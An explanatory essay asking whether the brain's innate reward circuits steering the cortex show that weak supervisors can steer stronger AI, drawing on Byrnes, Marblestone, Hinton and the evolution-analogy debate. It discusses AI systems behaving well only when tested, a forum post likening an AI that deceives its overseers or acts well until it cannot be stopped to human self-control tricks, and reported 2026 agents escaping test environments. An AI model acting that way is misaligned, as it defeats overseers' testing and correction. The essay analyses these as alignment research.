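# Does the brain's reward system show that a weak supervisor can steer a stronger learner?

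## What the argument claims, and the background needed to judge it

A small set of mostly innate circuits near the base of the human brain produces hunger, pain, fear and the pleasure of eating. A much larger set, mostly in the cortex, learns language, arithmetic, a trade and nearly everything else a person comes to know. Some writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, argue that the innate circuits shape what a person wants by supplying drives and rewards, even though these circuits cannot follow a conversation or plan a career. They conclude that a weak system already steers a strong one in every human brain, and that people might use similar means to steer AI systems more capable than themselves.

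The strength of this argument depends on the conclusion drawn from it. The mildest version offers an existence proof, a real case of a weak supervisor steering a stronger learner. That would show that such steering is possible, but not that it is likely or easy to repeat. The boldest version comes close to a plan for controlling machines smarter than any human. The two versions need very different evidence, most of it from neuroscience, so the anatomy has to come first.

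### The parts of the brain involved

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and people depend on it for speech, deliberate planning and the recognition of objects. Under a microscope it looks much the same from one region to the next, and many neuroscientists suspect that every region runs roughly the same learning procedure on different inputs. The cortex can do little at birth and acquires its abilities largely through experience.

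The striatum lies beneath the cortex, receives connections from most of it, and helps select actions and form habits. Studies cited in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) link its lower part, the ventral striatum, with the prediction of reward. They also link the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the cortex, with the size of the reward a person receives.

The hypothalamus, an almond-sized structure at the base of the brain, monitors the state of the body, adjusts temperature and hormones, and drives hunger and thirst. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and keeps breathing and heartbeat going. Its top part, the midbrain, has its own visual system, the superior colliculus. Adam Marblestone, a former research scientist on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, writes in an essay for Asterisk magazine that this structure detects movement, faces and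 threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

Dopamine is a chemical that one cell releases to influence others. Most of the dopamine neurons relevant here also have their cell bodies in the midbrain. They send long branches up to the striatum and the cortex, where dopamine affects both what the animal does now and how the connections between cells change, and therefore what the animal learns.

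Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, sorts all these parts of the brain by whether they learn their contents. His *learning subsystem* consists of the parts that learn within a lifetime, including the cortex, the striatum, the hippocampus (important for memory) and the cerebellum (important for movement). His *steering subsystem* is the mostly innate circuitry, chiefly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that generates drives, reflexes and primary rewards. Marblestone grants that the steering circuits also change somewhat with experience, though far less than the cortex does.

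This division differs from the more familiar one between the cortex and everything below it, which Byrnes used at first and dropped about a year later. He had reason to drop it, because a good deal of learned competence sits below the cortex. Skills practised until they are automatic may not need the cortex at all, according to research cited in *Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning* (2026).

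### Reward, value and learning within a lifetime

In the theory of reinforcement learning, which AI researchers and neuroscientists share, reward is a signal, a quantity that a learning procedure uses to make some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely. In everyday speech, a reward is a thing, such as a biscuit. *Value* is a prediction of how much reward the learner can expect from its present situation onward. Banknotes don't taste good, but they have value in this sense because they predict things that do.

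The reward prediction error connects the two. It is the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward that the learner had predicted. With *r* for the reward that has just arrived and *V* for value, and leaving out the discount that the full theory applies to distant rewards, the formula is:

error = *r* + *V*(new situation) − *V*(old situation)

After each step, the learner adds a fraction of the error to the old value. Suppose a tone always comes before a sip of juice worth 10 units, and the fraction is one tenth. On the first trial the learner expects nothing and gets 10, so the value of the tone rises from 0 to 1. On the second trial the error is 9 and the value rises to 1.9. After fifty trials the value is close to 10, and the juice produces almost no error. The tone now produces an error of nearly 10, because the learner can't predict it and it raises the expectation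 from 0 to nearly 10. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is about −10.

Neuroscientists found that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel these errors, and the finding made reinforcement learning a standard framework for thinking about the brain. In the formula, only *r* can come straight from the innate circuits, and both *V* terms are learned predictions, so a recording from a dopamine neuron doesn't directly show what the innate circuits have signalled. *Primary reward* is the part that innate circuits compute, before any learned prediction enters the sum. It matters most for an argument about weak supervisors because it is the supervisor's own contribution.

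Over many generations, natural selection shaped the circuits that compute primary reward within a single life. These circuits reward intermediate goals, such as food and warmth. As Marblestone points out in an Asterisk essay, feedback from survival and reproduction themselves would come too late, because an animal that had to learn from it would already be dead or have failed to mate. Play and exploration also feel rewarding, though they are useful only later, through the skills they build. The rewards differ between species, although the learning parts of mammalian brains have largely the same structure. Marblestone suggests that beavers may get a reward for picking up sticks, and notes that young squirrels attend to acorns.

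A student's wish to pass an exam is therefore learned under innate rewards, even though no innate circuit contains anything about exams. The brain interests those who worry about supervising AI because people end up wanting things that their innate rewards cannot refer to.

### Supervising work that the supervisor cannot check

Developers commonly shape the behaviour of a large AI model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. Human judgement takes the place of *r*. The method works to the extent that the raters can tell good answers from bad ones.

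OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) describes what happens beyond that point. A model more capable than any person might write millions of lines of new and possibly dangerous code that even expert programmers would struggle to understand. OpenAI calls humans "weak supervisors" of such a model. The paper tests a stand-in for the problem, in which a small model supervises a larger one, and warns that human feedback in its plain form could scale poorly to superhuman systems.

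Apart from the supervisor's ignorance, a second difficulty is that a capable system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks, calls this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (Magdaleno, 2026) reported the remark from a science festival in Tenerife. Better tools for reading code would help an ignorant supervisor if the system behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, but they would help much less if it misbehaves only when unobserved.

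Hinton doubts that people can keep control of AI systems by "just outthinking them", as quoted in *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026). He said this in August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems.

The steering subsystem is not smarter than the cortex either. No circuit in the hypothalamus can assess the interest rate on a mortgage, for example. Yet people generally eat, sleep, look for company and protect their children, even those clever enough to arrange their lives otherwise. Neuroscientists have noticed the parallel too. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), Anthony Zador said that alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, is in some sense the most fundamental of three large questions on which biology might offer insights to AI.

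### Four premises and three conclusions

People have made the argument in essays, posts and talks, mostly without setting out its steps. When reconstructed, it has four premises.

1. The supervisor is less capable than the learner.
2. The signal that the supervisor sends is narrow: it carries very little compared with what the learner knows.
3. That signal reliably shapes the learner's goals.
4. The same relation could hold between people and an AI system.

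The first premise is obvious for mathematics or conversation, but less so for the jobs that the steering circuits do, because natural selection has shaped how they do those jobs over a very long time.

The second premise, that the signal is narrow, makes the brain a more encouraging example, because steering looks more impressive the narrower the signal is. If the signal is broad, the brain is still a case of a weaker system steering a stronger one, but it is harder to imitate, because people would have to supply an AI with something comparably broad. Marblestone, who is friendly to the argument, would not accept this premise as it stands. He describes the brain's supervision signals as far more diverse and elaborate than the reward functions that AI developers use. Most of the dopamine research relevant to the argument concerns this premise.

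The word "reliably" in the third premise needs a standard. Hunger gets most people to eat on most days, but some people go on hunger strike. A species can easily survive such exceptions, but they might not be tolerable in a very powerful AI system. Evidence of reliability that would satisfy a biologist may therefore be too weak for an engineer.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which has the least support. The steering subsystem and the cortex share a body, a bloodstream, and an evolutionary history in which animals tended to leave fewer descendants if the two worked badly together. People and AI systems share none of this. The argument could still succeed, but someone would have to identify which features of the brain's arrangement make the steering work and then show that people could reproduce them.

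Three conclusions are on offer, each stronger than the last:

- **Such steering is possible.** At least one weaker system steers a stronger one.
- **The brain shows how it is done.** Neuroscience has found, or can find, the mechanism in enough detail for an engineer to use.
- **People can therefore do it with AI.**

The possibility claim needs only the first and third premises to hold in a single case. It counts only against the view that a less intelligent thing can never, in principle, control a more intelligent one. The claim about mechanism could be true while the claim about AI is false, for instance if the mechanism works only on a learner that has been under innate rewards since before birth. People might also learn to steer strong AI by methods that owe nothing to the brain. The last conclusion would then be right that strong AI can be steered, but this would not follow from the facts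 about the brain.

### From a forum post to Hinton's mother and baby

The comparison was made well before the current interest in it. In April 2017 a pseudonymous contributor to LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, asked whether nature had already solved the alignment problem. The contributor described the cortex as something like an AI tool that evolved to serve an older "monkey brain". At first the older brain used it sparingly, for particular tasks. As better innate controls evolved, the cortex gained more freedom to act. On this view, humans are imperfectly aligned AIs. Elon Musk has made a similar point in passing, that the cortex serves the limbic system, an older group of emotional circuits.

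The rest of the post is less comforting, because it compares tricks people use to motivate themselves with ways an AI might deceive its overseers. Someone who never gets to the gym pays in advance for a training course, so that the thought of wasting money will make him go. The contributor compares him to a well-meaning superintelligence that hides an approaching asteroid from its human overseers until they have no choice but to release it. In one of the other comparisons, people make a productivity system pleasant to use and add the unpleasant work once the habit has formed, much as a treacherous AI might behave well until nobody could stop it.

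These tricks seem to count against the third premise, since in each of them the learner gets around its supervisor. One reader of the post disputed this, arguing that all motives, noble and base, come from the older circuits. On this view, doing homework may be unrewarding while the thought "I am doing my homework" is rewarding. The man at the gym would then have two competing innate rewards, and the steering circuits would be in charge whichever won. This is a good reply, but if every human action, including every act of self-denial, counts as successful steering, then no behaviour could show that the steering had failed, and we could learn nothing from the third premise about how far a supervisor can trust its learner.

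Other readers objected to the role the analogy gives the older brain, which took no active part in designing the cortex. Evolution built both slowly, with time to discard what did not work, and AI developers under competitive pressure may not have that time. One reader also noted that the post never concludes that the cortex is a success, which seems right. The contributor hesitantly defends the claim that a weak supervisor can steer a stronger learner, and says many of the inferences drawn from it are likely flawed.

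Byrnes took up the question of mechanism in 2020, in *Inner alignment in the brain*. He wanted a concrete way to think about artificial general intelligence (AI with something like the full range of human abilities) before it exists. Theorists can study intelligence in the abstract, and engineers can study today's systems. Byrnes preferred to start with the human brain, the one general intelligence available, because hardly anyone was doing so. He credited the cortex with essentially all the intelligent things that humans do. He thought the structures beneath it were roughly as capable as AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II. In his view, these structures matter for AI safety because they send training signals up to the cortex.

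He then pointed out that the cortex is a black box to the system that teaches it. The cortex learns its concepts, and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent them, so evolution can't wire the concept "spider" directly to a fear circuit. Byrnes's example shows a way around this problem. When the superior colliculus detects a black scuttling thing, the body turns toward it, flinches and speeds up its heartbeat. Meanwhile the cortex receives a much richer view of the spider, along with a signal that the heart is racing, and learns to connect the two. Afterwards the mere thought of a spider can set the heart racing. The innate circuit has indirectly influenced a concept that it can't represent. Byrnes has since developed this into a theory of "thought assessors", learned circuits that predict particular responses of the steering subsystem.

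Byrnes more or less takes for granted that steering is possible, and works on the mechanism. He asked whether someone could build a general AI that was pro-social for the same underlying reason that people sometimes are, and whether it would work reliably, but wrote, "I don't have answers to those questions." In 2021 he added a note withdrawing the post's account of how the cortex learns to set off bodily reactions in advance.

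Hinton's version of the argument is the one that reached the newspapers. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that "the only model we have" of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby", and he urged developers to build maternal instincts into AI (Rogelberg 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). In Tenerife in October 2026, according to Magdaleno, he explained that a baby's crying can determine what its mother does because her instinct pushes her to respond. He also argued that a well-designed superintelligence would keep its concern for people even if it could rewrite its own code. A mother may wish she could sleep while her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct, because she knows that the baby would suffer.

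The last point is the most interesting part of the proposal, but it is hard to reconcile with the example of the man at the gym, who would be glad to be rid of his laziness. People endorse some of their innate drives and try to defeat others. An AI might protect a drive it endorsed, but it would look for ways to escape one it wanted to be rid of.

"Control" also overstates what the baby has. The baby gets fed and comforted, but it does not choose the mother's job or overrule her about medicine. One of Hinton's slides at a Toronto conference in 2026, as described in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, had the AI wanting humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". People in that future are safe and looked after, but they are not in charge. The baby example is therefore not enough to support the hope that weak supervisors will be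 able to correct a strong AI, rather than merely be loved by it.

Hinton claims that such control is possible and recommends that people attempt it with AI, but he does not explain how. In Toronto he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far", and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no established method for making a superintelligent system put human safety first. A LessWrong reply, *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, concedes that an AI that relates to people as a healthy mother does to her children may not be a terrible idea, but objects that nobody is anywhere near able to produce that relationship with precision. Technical work that takes up Hinton's proposal has begun to appear, such as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which concerns neural networks that learn care and preserve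 it.

Marblestone's essay connects Hinton's idea to Byrnes's work. He writes that, in light of Byrnes's framework, Hinton's "wacky-sounding idea" could become a research programme, if a speculative one: find the circuits that make mammals care for one another, compare them across species with different social instincts, and learn how innate signals produce the learned concept of friendliness. Reading Hinton and Byrnes together also clarifies who supervises whom. When the baby cries, circuits in the mother's own brain turn the crying into a motive, so the baby doesn't compute her rewards. Evolution put those circuits there long before the baby was born. People who tried to copy this arrangement would have to design the drive, as evolution did, and later depend on it, as the baby does. Nearly all the difficulty lies in designing the drive, and the baby's example doesn't show how to do that.

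Marblestone expects more from neuroscience than Byrnes did in 2020. He argues that AI research has largely mastered architectures and learning rules but has barely explored what training signals to use. The introduction to his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, calls reward functions the brain's "secret sauce". He defends the claim about mechanism as something neuroscience might establish, but he does not defend the claim about AI. He cautions that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to an artificial superintelligence, and he asks readers not to oversell the approach as a near-term or straightforward path.

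Marblestone also writes that Byrnes's theory has little relevance to AI safety if large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, are enough to produce truly general intelligence. Byrnes expects that they won't be, and that developers will end up with something more like a brain, which learns continuously under a fixed set of built-in rewards. Marblestone's condition has become more pressing since he wrote it, because the agents that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 ran on large language models.

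## Identifying the supervisor, the learner and the gap between them

To judge the argument's first premise, that the supervisor is less capable than the learner, we need to know which parts of the brain are the supervisor and which are the learner. Byrnes sorts them by whether they *learn from scratch*, a test he explains in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of a series on brain-like AI that he last revised in January 2026. A part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only as the animal learns. An AI model that starts from random numbers also learns from scratch, and so does a blank flash drive, in a loose sense, because nobody can get information out of it before putting some in.

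Byrnes proposes that everything in his learning subsystem learns from scratch, including the amygdala, a region important in fear. The steering subsystem doesn't, and it is active and useful from birth. In 2024 he moved the pallidum, a group of structures deep in the forebrain, out of the learning subsystem because he had come to see parts of it as an extension of the brainstem's arousal system.

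A region can pass this test and still contain much that is innate, because the test rules out only ready-made competence. The region needs an innate learning rule, large-scale wiring and settings, such as how fast each part learns. Byrnes says the cortex would pass even if it ran 50,000 wildly different learning rules in 50,000 places, though he doubts that it does.

### Small, but not simple

The learner is much larger than the supervisor. By the figures that Byrnes cites, the cortex and striatum make up about 80 per cent of the human brain's volume and the cerebellum about 10 per cent. The learner also has far more neurons. The cerebellum alone contains about 50 billion granule cells, very small neurons that outnumber all the brain's other neurons combined. Volume is only a rough guide to neuron number, because neurons differ in size. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain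 scaling in mammalian evolution*, compared 41 mammal species and traced the variety among their brains to changes in both the number and the size of neurons. But no plausible correction for neuron size would give the supervisor more neurons than the learner.

The imbalance is greater in humans than in most animals. The telencephalon, which consists mostly of cortex and striatum, takes up 22 per cent of a frog's brain, 51 per cent of a chicken's and 87 per cent of a human's, according to figures that Byrnes collected. If innate circuits steer all three animals, steering has kept working as the learner grew much larger relative to its supervisor. This is probably the most encouraging anatomical fact for anyone who hopes to supervise ever larger AI systems. But evolution also reworked the steering circuits over a very long time.

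Cell types in the mouse brain, however, are most varied outside the cortex, in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. This finding comes from atlases of the whole mouse brain that several teams published in 2023, which distinguish thousands of types. To make such an atlas, researchers take cells, or just their nuclei, from every region of a brain, read which genes are active in each one, and group the cells with similar activity. They then use other methods to find where in the tissue each group lies. Neuroscientists had expected great variety in the cortex. Richard Masland, who worked on the retina, once estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types.

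Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, explain this pattern with Byrnes's division. They argue that learning regions grow by adding copies of a small circuit, which is a column of cells in the cortex and a different circuit in the cerebellum, much as AI models grow by adding more adjustable numbers. They argue that steering regions grow by adding new types of cell, because each innate behaviour poses a different problem and needs its own circuit.

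They express the contrast as two power laws. If a region has *N* neurons and *T* cell types, then

*T* = *c* × *N*^*a*

where *c* is a constant and the exponent *a* sets how quickly types accumulate as regions get larger. Suppose one region has 100 times as many neurons as another. It would have 10 times as many types if the exponent were 0.5, 100 times as many if it were 1, and 1,000 times as many if it were 1.5. Those values are only illustrations. Chen and Macosko describe the relation as sublinear (an exponent below 1) in learning regions and superlinear (an exponent above 1) in steering regions, but their text doesn't give a value for either.

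The missing number matters most for the steering regions. With any exponent above 1, types increase faster than neurons, so the average type must have fewer cells in larger regions, which can't continue indefinitely. An exponent slightly below 1 would support much the same biological explanation without this problem. The number of types also depends on how finely researchers divide the cells.

Chen and Macosko plot counts of neurons and cell types from regions of the mouse brain, but "growing by adding types" is a claim about evolution, for which they rely on other evidence. The human cortex has doubled in size compared with the chimpanzee's over about 6 million years, largely because the cells that give rise to cortical neurons multiplied more. The midbrain, by contrast, seems to have gained new cell types even in recent evolutionary time.

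The preprint appeared in February 2026 with the label "not peer-reviewed", and no journal version seems to have followed by October. It also does not give Byrnes's theory independent support, because Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and helping with the writing, and they thank Marblestone for conversations. The atlas data are more independent, since several groups collected them, but they show where the cell types are, not what the cells do. The thalamus fits the scheme awkwardly because it is among the most varied regions, yet Byrnes sees it mainly as part of the cortex's machinery. Marblestone himself wrote in Asterisk that the theory is "far from validated in its details".

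Even so, an innate circuit could plausibly need many specialised parts. To make an animal swallow, a circuit in the brainstem has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order. It also has to track what is in the mouth and stomach, and coordinate with breathing so that food stays out of the airway. Chen and Macosko count swallowing as one of hundreds of such routines, and compare the circuits to tax software, in which programmers have to write out each rule and exception.

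The drives look equally specialised. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch or nausea, and reports of patients who felt despair or shame when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. Those reports show that stimulating one spot can set off shame, but they don't show that the circuits there determine when a person should feel it.

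### How much the genome can specify

The size of the genome limits how much innate detail these circuits can have. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which requires 2 bits to record, so the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A person has two copies of the genome, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little information.

The amount available for innate drives must be much smaller. The same DNA also has to build the liver and the immune system. Long stretches are repetitive or show no sign that natural selection preserves their exact sequence, and different sequences can code for the same amino acid. Some of the DNA must also specify the wiring and learning rules of the brain's learning regions. Nobody knows how much is left for the steering subsystem. One per cent of the total would be 7.5 megabytes, roughly the plain text of a dozen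 novels. That would be thousands of times smaller than today's large AI models, but very long for a reward function.

The same limit makes detailed innate wiring in the learner implausible. The entire genome would supply about an eighth of a bit for each of the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, but choosing between two possible partners for a cell takes a whole bit. Genes must therefore specify general rules of growth, which leave the fine connections to chance or experience.

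Byrnes suspects that many of these connections are random. Granule cells seem to mix incoming signals in many combinations, some of which happen to be useful. If the mixing is random, the cells further along can't innately prefer the useful combinations and have to learn which they are. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the comparable connections. Byrnes says he isn't sure about the experimental evidence in vertebrates.

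The supervisor is small but not simple, which makes the brain a less encouraging example. The hypothalamus doesn't support the hope that a handful of rules could steer a powerful AI. AlphaZero, the DeepMind game-playing program that Chen and Macosko use as an illustration, is a better example of learning from a simple supervisor. It received +1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing, and became better than any human player, even though a rule that detects checkmate contains no strategy. So a very weak supervisor can produce a very strong learner, as long as somebody can define success exactly. The brain still adds something as an example because its innate circuits have to deal with matters such as friendship and raising children, where nobody can define success that way.

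### Evolution, innate drives or parents

Writers who compare people with AI mean different things by "the supervisor". Some mean the steering subsystem, some mean evolution, and others mean parents or the wider culture. Each choice calls for a different test of whether the supervisor succeeded.

Anyone who calls human beings well or badly aligned has to say what they are supposed to be aligned with. A monk who fasts and keeps a vow of celibacy succeeds by the norms of his monastery but fails by the standard of reproduction. By the standard of innate reward, the result is mixed, because he overrides hunger and sexual desire but may enjoy calm, company and the respect of his fellow monks.

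Evolution fits the role of supervisor poorly because feedback from reproduction comes too late for an individual to learn from it. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an online essay, also objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals. But it accepts that the comparison can still work if we treat reproductive success as the score in a training process and ask whether the creatures it produces care about that score.

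Even with the steering subsystem as supervisor, "success" is ambiguous. A learner might pursue the reward signal itself, or the things it came to value because they were rewarding. Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, imagines a button that would give someone the maximum possible reward and also kill a member of their family. Most people wouldn't press it. They would fail to maximise reward, but they would behave just as we'd want an AI to behave in their place. Pope also gives the example of a child who grows up happily with dogs and, as an adult, doesn't want a future without them.

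At least early on, parents know far more than a small child does, so they aren't weak supervisors. They can also explain themselves, which no circuit in the hypothalamus can do. In one respect, parents are more like the people who rate an AI model's answers than the steering subsystem is, because parents and raters both judge behaviour with learned concepts such as rudeness and honesty.

But praise and blame work only on someone who cares about them. Byrnes argues that some people with psychopathic traits can explain what fairness or honour requires without being moved by it, because their social drives differ from most people's. If he is right, parents and culture do much of their steering through innate drives, and a well-behaved adult is evidence that upbringing and those drives work in combination, not that the hypothalamus is enough by itself.

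### The dispute over the evolution analogy

The human case looks like bad news for AI safety if evolution is the supervisor, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues. Natural selection favoured *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly the number of copies of its genes an organism leaves behind, including copies its relatives pass on. That criterion is simple and exact, and selection applied it for a very long time. Yet the humans it produced want food, sex, status and love, and many use contraception. Yudkowsky concludes that developers could train an AI hard on an exact objective and still get a system that doesn't pursue it, especially in conditions unlike its training.

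Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added a claim about speed, which he called the "sharp left turn". As Pope restates the argument in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, evolution built a learner, the human mind, whose abilities then grew far faster than evolution could improve them. Civilisation appeared in very little evolutionary time. AI training might likewise produce something inside the system that gains abilities much faster than training can add them. Soares fears that methods for keeping the system's goals as intended would stop working at about that point.

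Byrnes disagrees with this account of how people will build AI. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he says the analogy holds only if three things are true: an automated search finds the AI's algorithm, the search does the real design work, and the finished AI thinks without the search still running. He expects at least one of these to be false.

Inventors of flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding machines over many generations. People also designed the standard learning algorithms themselves. Byrnes thinks this is because automated search suits programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs, whereas learning algorithms take a lot of compute and rest on fairly simple principles. He prefers to compare evolution to the engineers, the genome to the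 code they write, a human lifetime to the AI's training, and the adult to the trained AI.

Large language models weaken this objection, because they can pick up a pattern within a single conversation using a procedure that nobody wrote. Byrnes acknowledged something similar in an update about GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, but he doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for general intelligence. Readers who think it might be enough have less reason to accept his objection. Byrnes also wrote that he had no idea which of the two routes would make safety easier, so he didn't mean the objection as reassurance.

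Pope sees a different flaw. Natural selection never acted directly on anyone's values. It acted on genes, which shaped reward circuits and a way of learning, and these produced values over a lifetime. He argues that once we know someone's reward circuits, way of learning and surroundings, their evolutionary history doesn't help us predict what they will want. AI training changes the system's own processing directly, much as experience changes a brain. Researchers can also study billions of human lives but only one instance of human evolution. On the sharp left turn, Pope thinks human abilities grew rapidly for reasons specific to evolution.

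Pope also argues that evolution could not have made people value genetic fitness. Early humans had no such concept, so no group of them cared about it more than another, and selection had no variation to act on. This argument is persuasive about evolution but only partly reassuring about AI. One reader replied that evolution had produced only values that were easy enough to instill. Developers may not be able to limit themselves to such values if they want an AI to care about something as abstract as acting ethically.

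Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate choosing the rewards from learning from them. A designer can choose rewards that don't capture what they want, which AI researchers call a failure of *outer alignment*. Or the rewards can be right and the learner can still acquire the wrong goals, a failure of *inner alignment*. Yudkowsky's comparison covers both steps, from reproduction to what people want, while Pope's covers only the second, from innate reward to what people want.

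The hope that a weak supervisor can steer a strong learner also concerns that later step, with the steering subsystem as the supervisor and evolution as the designer. Developers will have to get both steps right. Even if innate circuits steer the cortex well, that doesn't show that anyone can choose the right rewards. The reward that evolved for eating sugar, for example, now leads people to eat too much of it where it is cheap.

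### Objections to the division itself

The division resembles Paul MacLean's "triune brain", a theory from the 1960s and 1970s that neuroscientists have rejected. MacLean described three layers that evolved one after another: a reptilian core, an emotional limbic system and a reasoning neocortex. But the earliest vertebrates, about half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three. Byrnes accepts this and admits that his own picture looks suspiciously similar to MacLean's, but he divides brain regions by how they get their abilities, not by their age. Chen and Macosko defend the division in the same way, and point out that even fruit flies have a learning region, the mushroom body.

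MacLean's error therefore does not undermine the division, but it should discourage the popular idea that base urges come from below the cortex and noble aims from the cortex itself. Byrnes, Chen and Macosko all place social feelings such as compassion among the innate drives, along with curiosity, for which the case is weaker. When a reader suggested to Byrnes that curiosity might come from how the cortex is organised, he replied that it can be somewhat arbitrary whether a connection between the cortex and the steering subsystem belongs to one or the other. To that extent, the claim that all motives come from the steering subsystem depends on how one assigns such connections.

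A more serious challenge comes from psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. In most people, a patch of cortex in about the same position responds to faces, and the language areas are arranged in much the same way. Byrnes can answer that innate wiring brings similar signals to the same places in everyone, so similar skills develop there. Innate competence in the cortex would be harder for him to explain. It would also weaken the comparison with AI, because if the cortex were innately suited to working with the hypothalamus, some of the apparent success of steering would be due to the learner.

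Studies of newborns should settle whether the cortex learns from scratch, but newborns are difficult to study. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control the eyes, face or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. On the other hand, researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue. A three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn, and some learning may begin in the womb. There is no obvious moment at which to look for an untrained cortex, because the brain keeps forming and pruning connections while it learns. Byrnes says that his confidence comes mostly from how many facts he has managed to explain by assuming that the cortex learns from scratch. That gives him a reason to continue, but others will find this kind of evidence hard to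 check.

The hypothalamus also changes with experience. A mouse that keeps winning fights becomes more aggressive through a change in its hypothalamus, and a rat that repeatedly runs dangerously short of salt develops a stronger appetite for it. Byrnes compares these changes to a counter in a computer program. Perhaps one number changes, in a way that evolution has set up, whereas a learning region may adjust millions. He also asks whether a larger circuit would work better after training. A larger cortex probably would, but the question hardly makes sense for a tally of fights. The distinction seems sound, although he allows that there could be intermediate cases. These changes still mean that the supervisor's priorities shift with age and experience, so the cortex doesn't learn under one constant reward function.

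The cortex also influences the steering circuits. People can hold their breath or keep still for an injection, and learned signals enter into the calculation of reward. According to Asterisk, young songbirds, for example, memorise an older bird's song, and their dopamine neurons then respond to how closely each sung note matches it. Although the urge to copy is innate, the standard for judging the copy is learned. In such cases the supervisor's judgement depends partly on information from the learner, which an engineer would regard as a risk because the learner can distort that information.

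The phrase "training the cortex" is imprecise, because much of the innate circuits' effect on the cortex is indirect. The short bursts and dips of dopamine that signal prediction errors, known as *phasic* dopamine, act most strongly on the striatum, which then affects the cortex through a loop through the thalamus. The innate circuits are still training the learner, since the striatum is also part of the learning subsystem.

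## Measuring the reward signal: one average or a whole distribution

The argument's second premise is that the supervisor sends the learner very little information. Dopamine is the natural place to test this, because its bursts and dips train the striatum. Recordings published since 2020 suggest that different dopamine neurons signal different numbers, which together describe the whole spread of rewards an animal might get. The long-standing view was that they all signal roughly the same number. Whether the newer finding makes the supervisor's signal richer depends on which part of the dopamine signal comes from the supervisor.

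### The single-number account

The standard view goes back to Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), who argued in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that some dopamine neurons in monkeys signal errors in the prediction of reward. The theory uses the error from temporal-difference learning, an AI method in which the learner corrects each prediction by comparing it with the next one, so that it doesn't have to wait for the final outcome. With the discount for delay included, the reward prediction error δ (delta) is

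δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

As before, *r* is the reward that has just arrived, and *V* is the learned value of a situation, either the old one, *s*, or the new one, *s′*. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step further away counts for 90 per cent as much, and a reward two steps further away counts for 81 per cent as much.

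Suppose a light comes on, a short pause follows, and then the animal gets juice worth 10 units. Suppose also that the learner adds half of each error to the old value. On the first trial nothing predicts the juice, so it produces an error of 10, and the value of the pause rises from 0 to 5. The light's value stays at 0 because the pause was still worth 0 when it began. On the second trial the start of the pause produces an error of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which raises the light's value to 2.25. The juice now produces an error of only 5.

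After many trials the pause is worth 10 and the light is worth 9. Neither the juice nor the start of the pause produces an error. The light still comes as a surprise, and its error is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Dopamine neurons in monkeys showed the same shift. They responded to the juice at first, and then to the cue once the monkey had learned what it meant.

The theory has had critics since then, but *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, June 2026) describes a mouse experiment that supports it. The researchers replaced water rewards with pulses of light that stimulated dopamine axons directly, which let them study the learning without a natural reward.

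### Which part comes from the supervisor

In the juice example, no reward has arrived when the light comes on, so *r* is 0 and the whole burst of 8.1 is learned prediction. On the first trial, both values are 0 when the juice arrives, so the whole burst of 10 is primary reward. Later, the innate circuits still signal 10 for every sip, but the prediction cancels it and the dopamine neurons hardly respond.

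So dopamine can surge when the supervisor has sent nothing and stay flat when it has sent a lot. Even if dopamine neurons carry a rich signal, researchers can credit that richness to the supervisor only if they show that it is in *r*, the only term that innate circuits supply directly.

### How cells can learn a whole distribution

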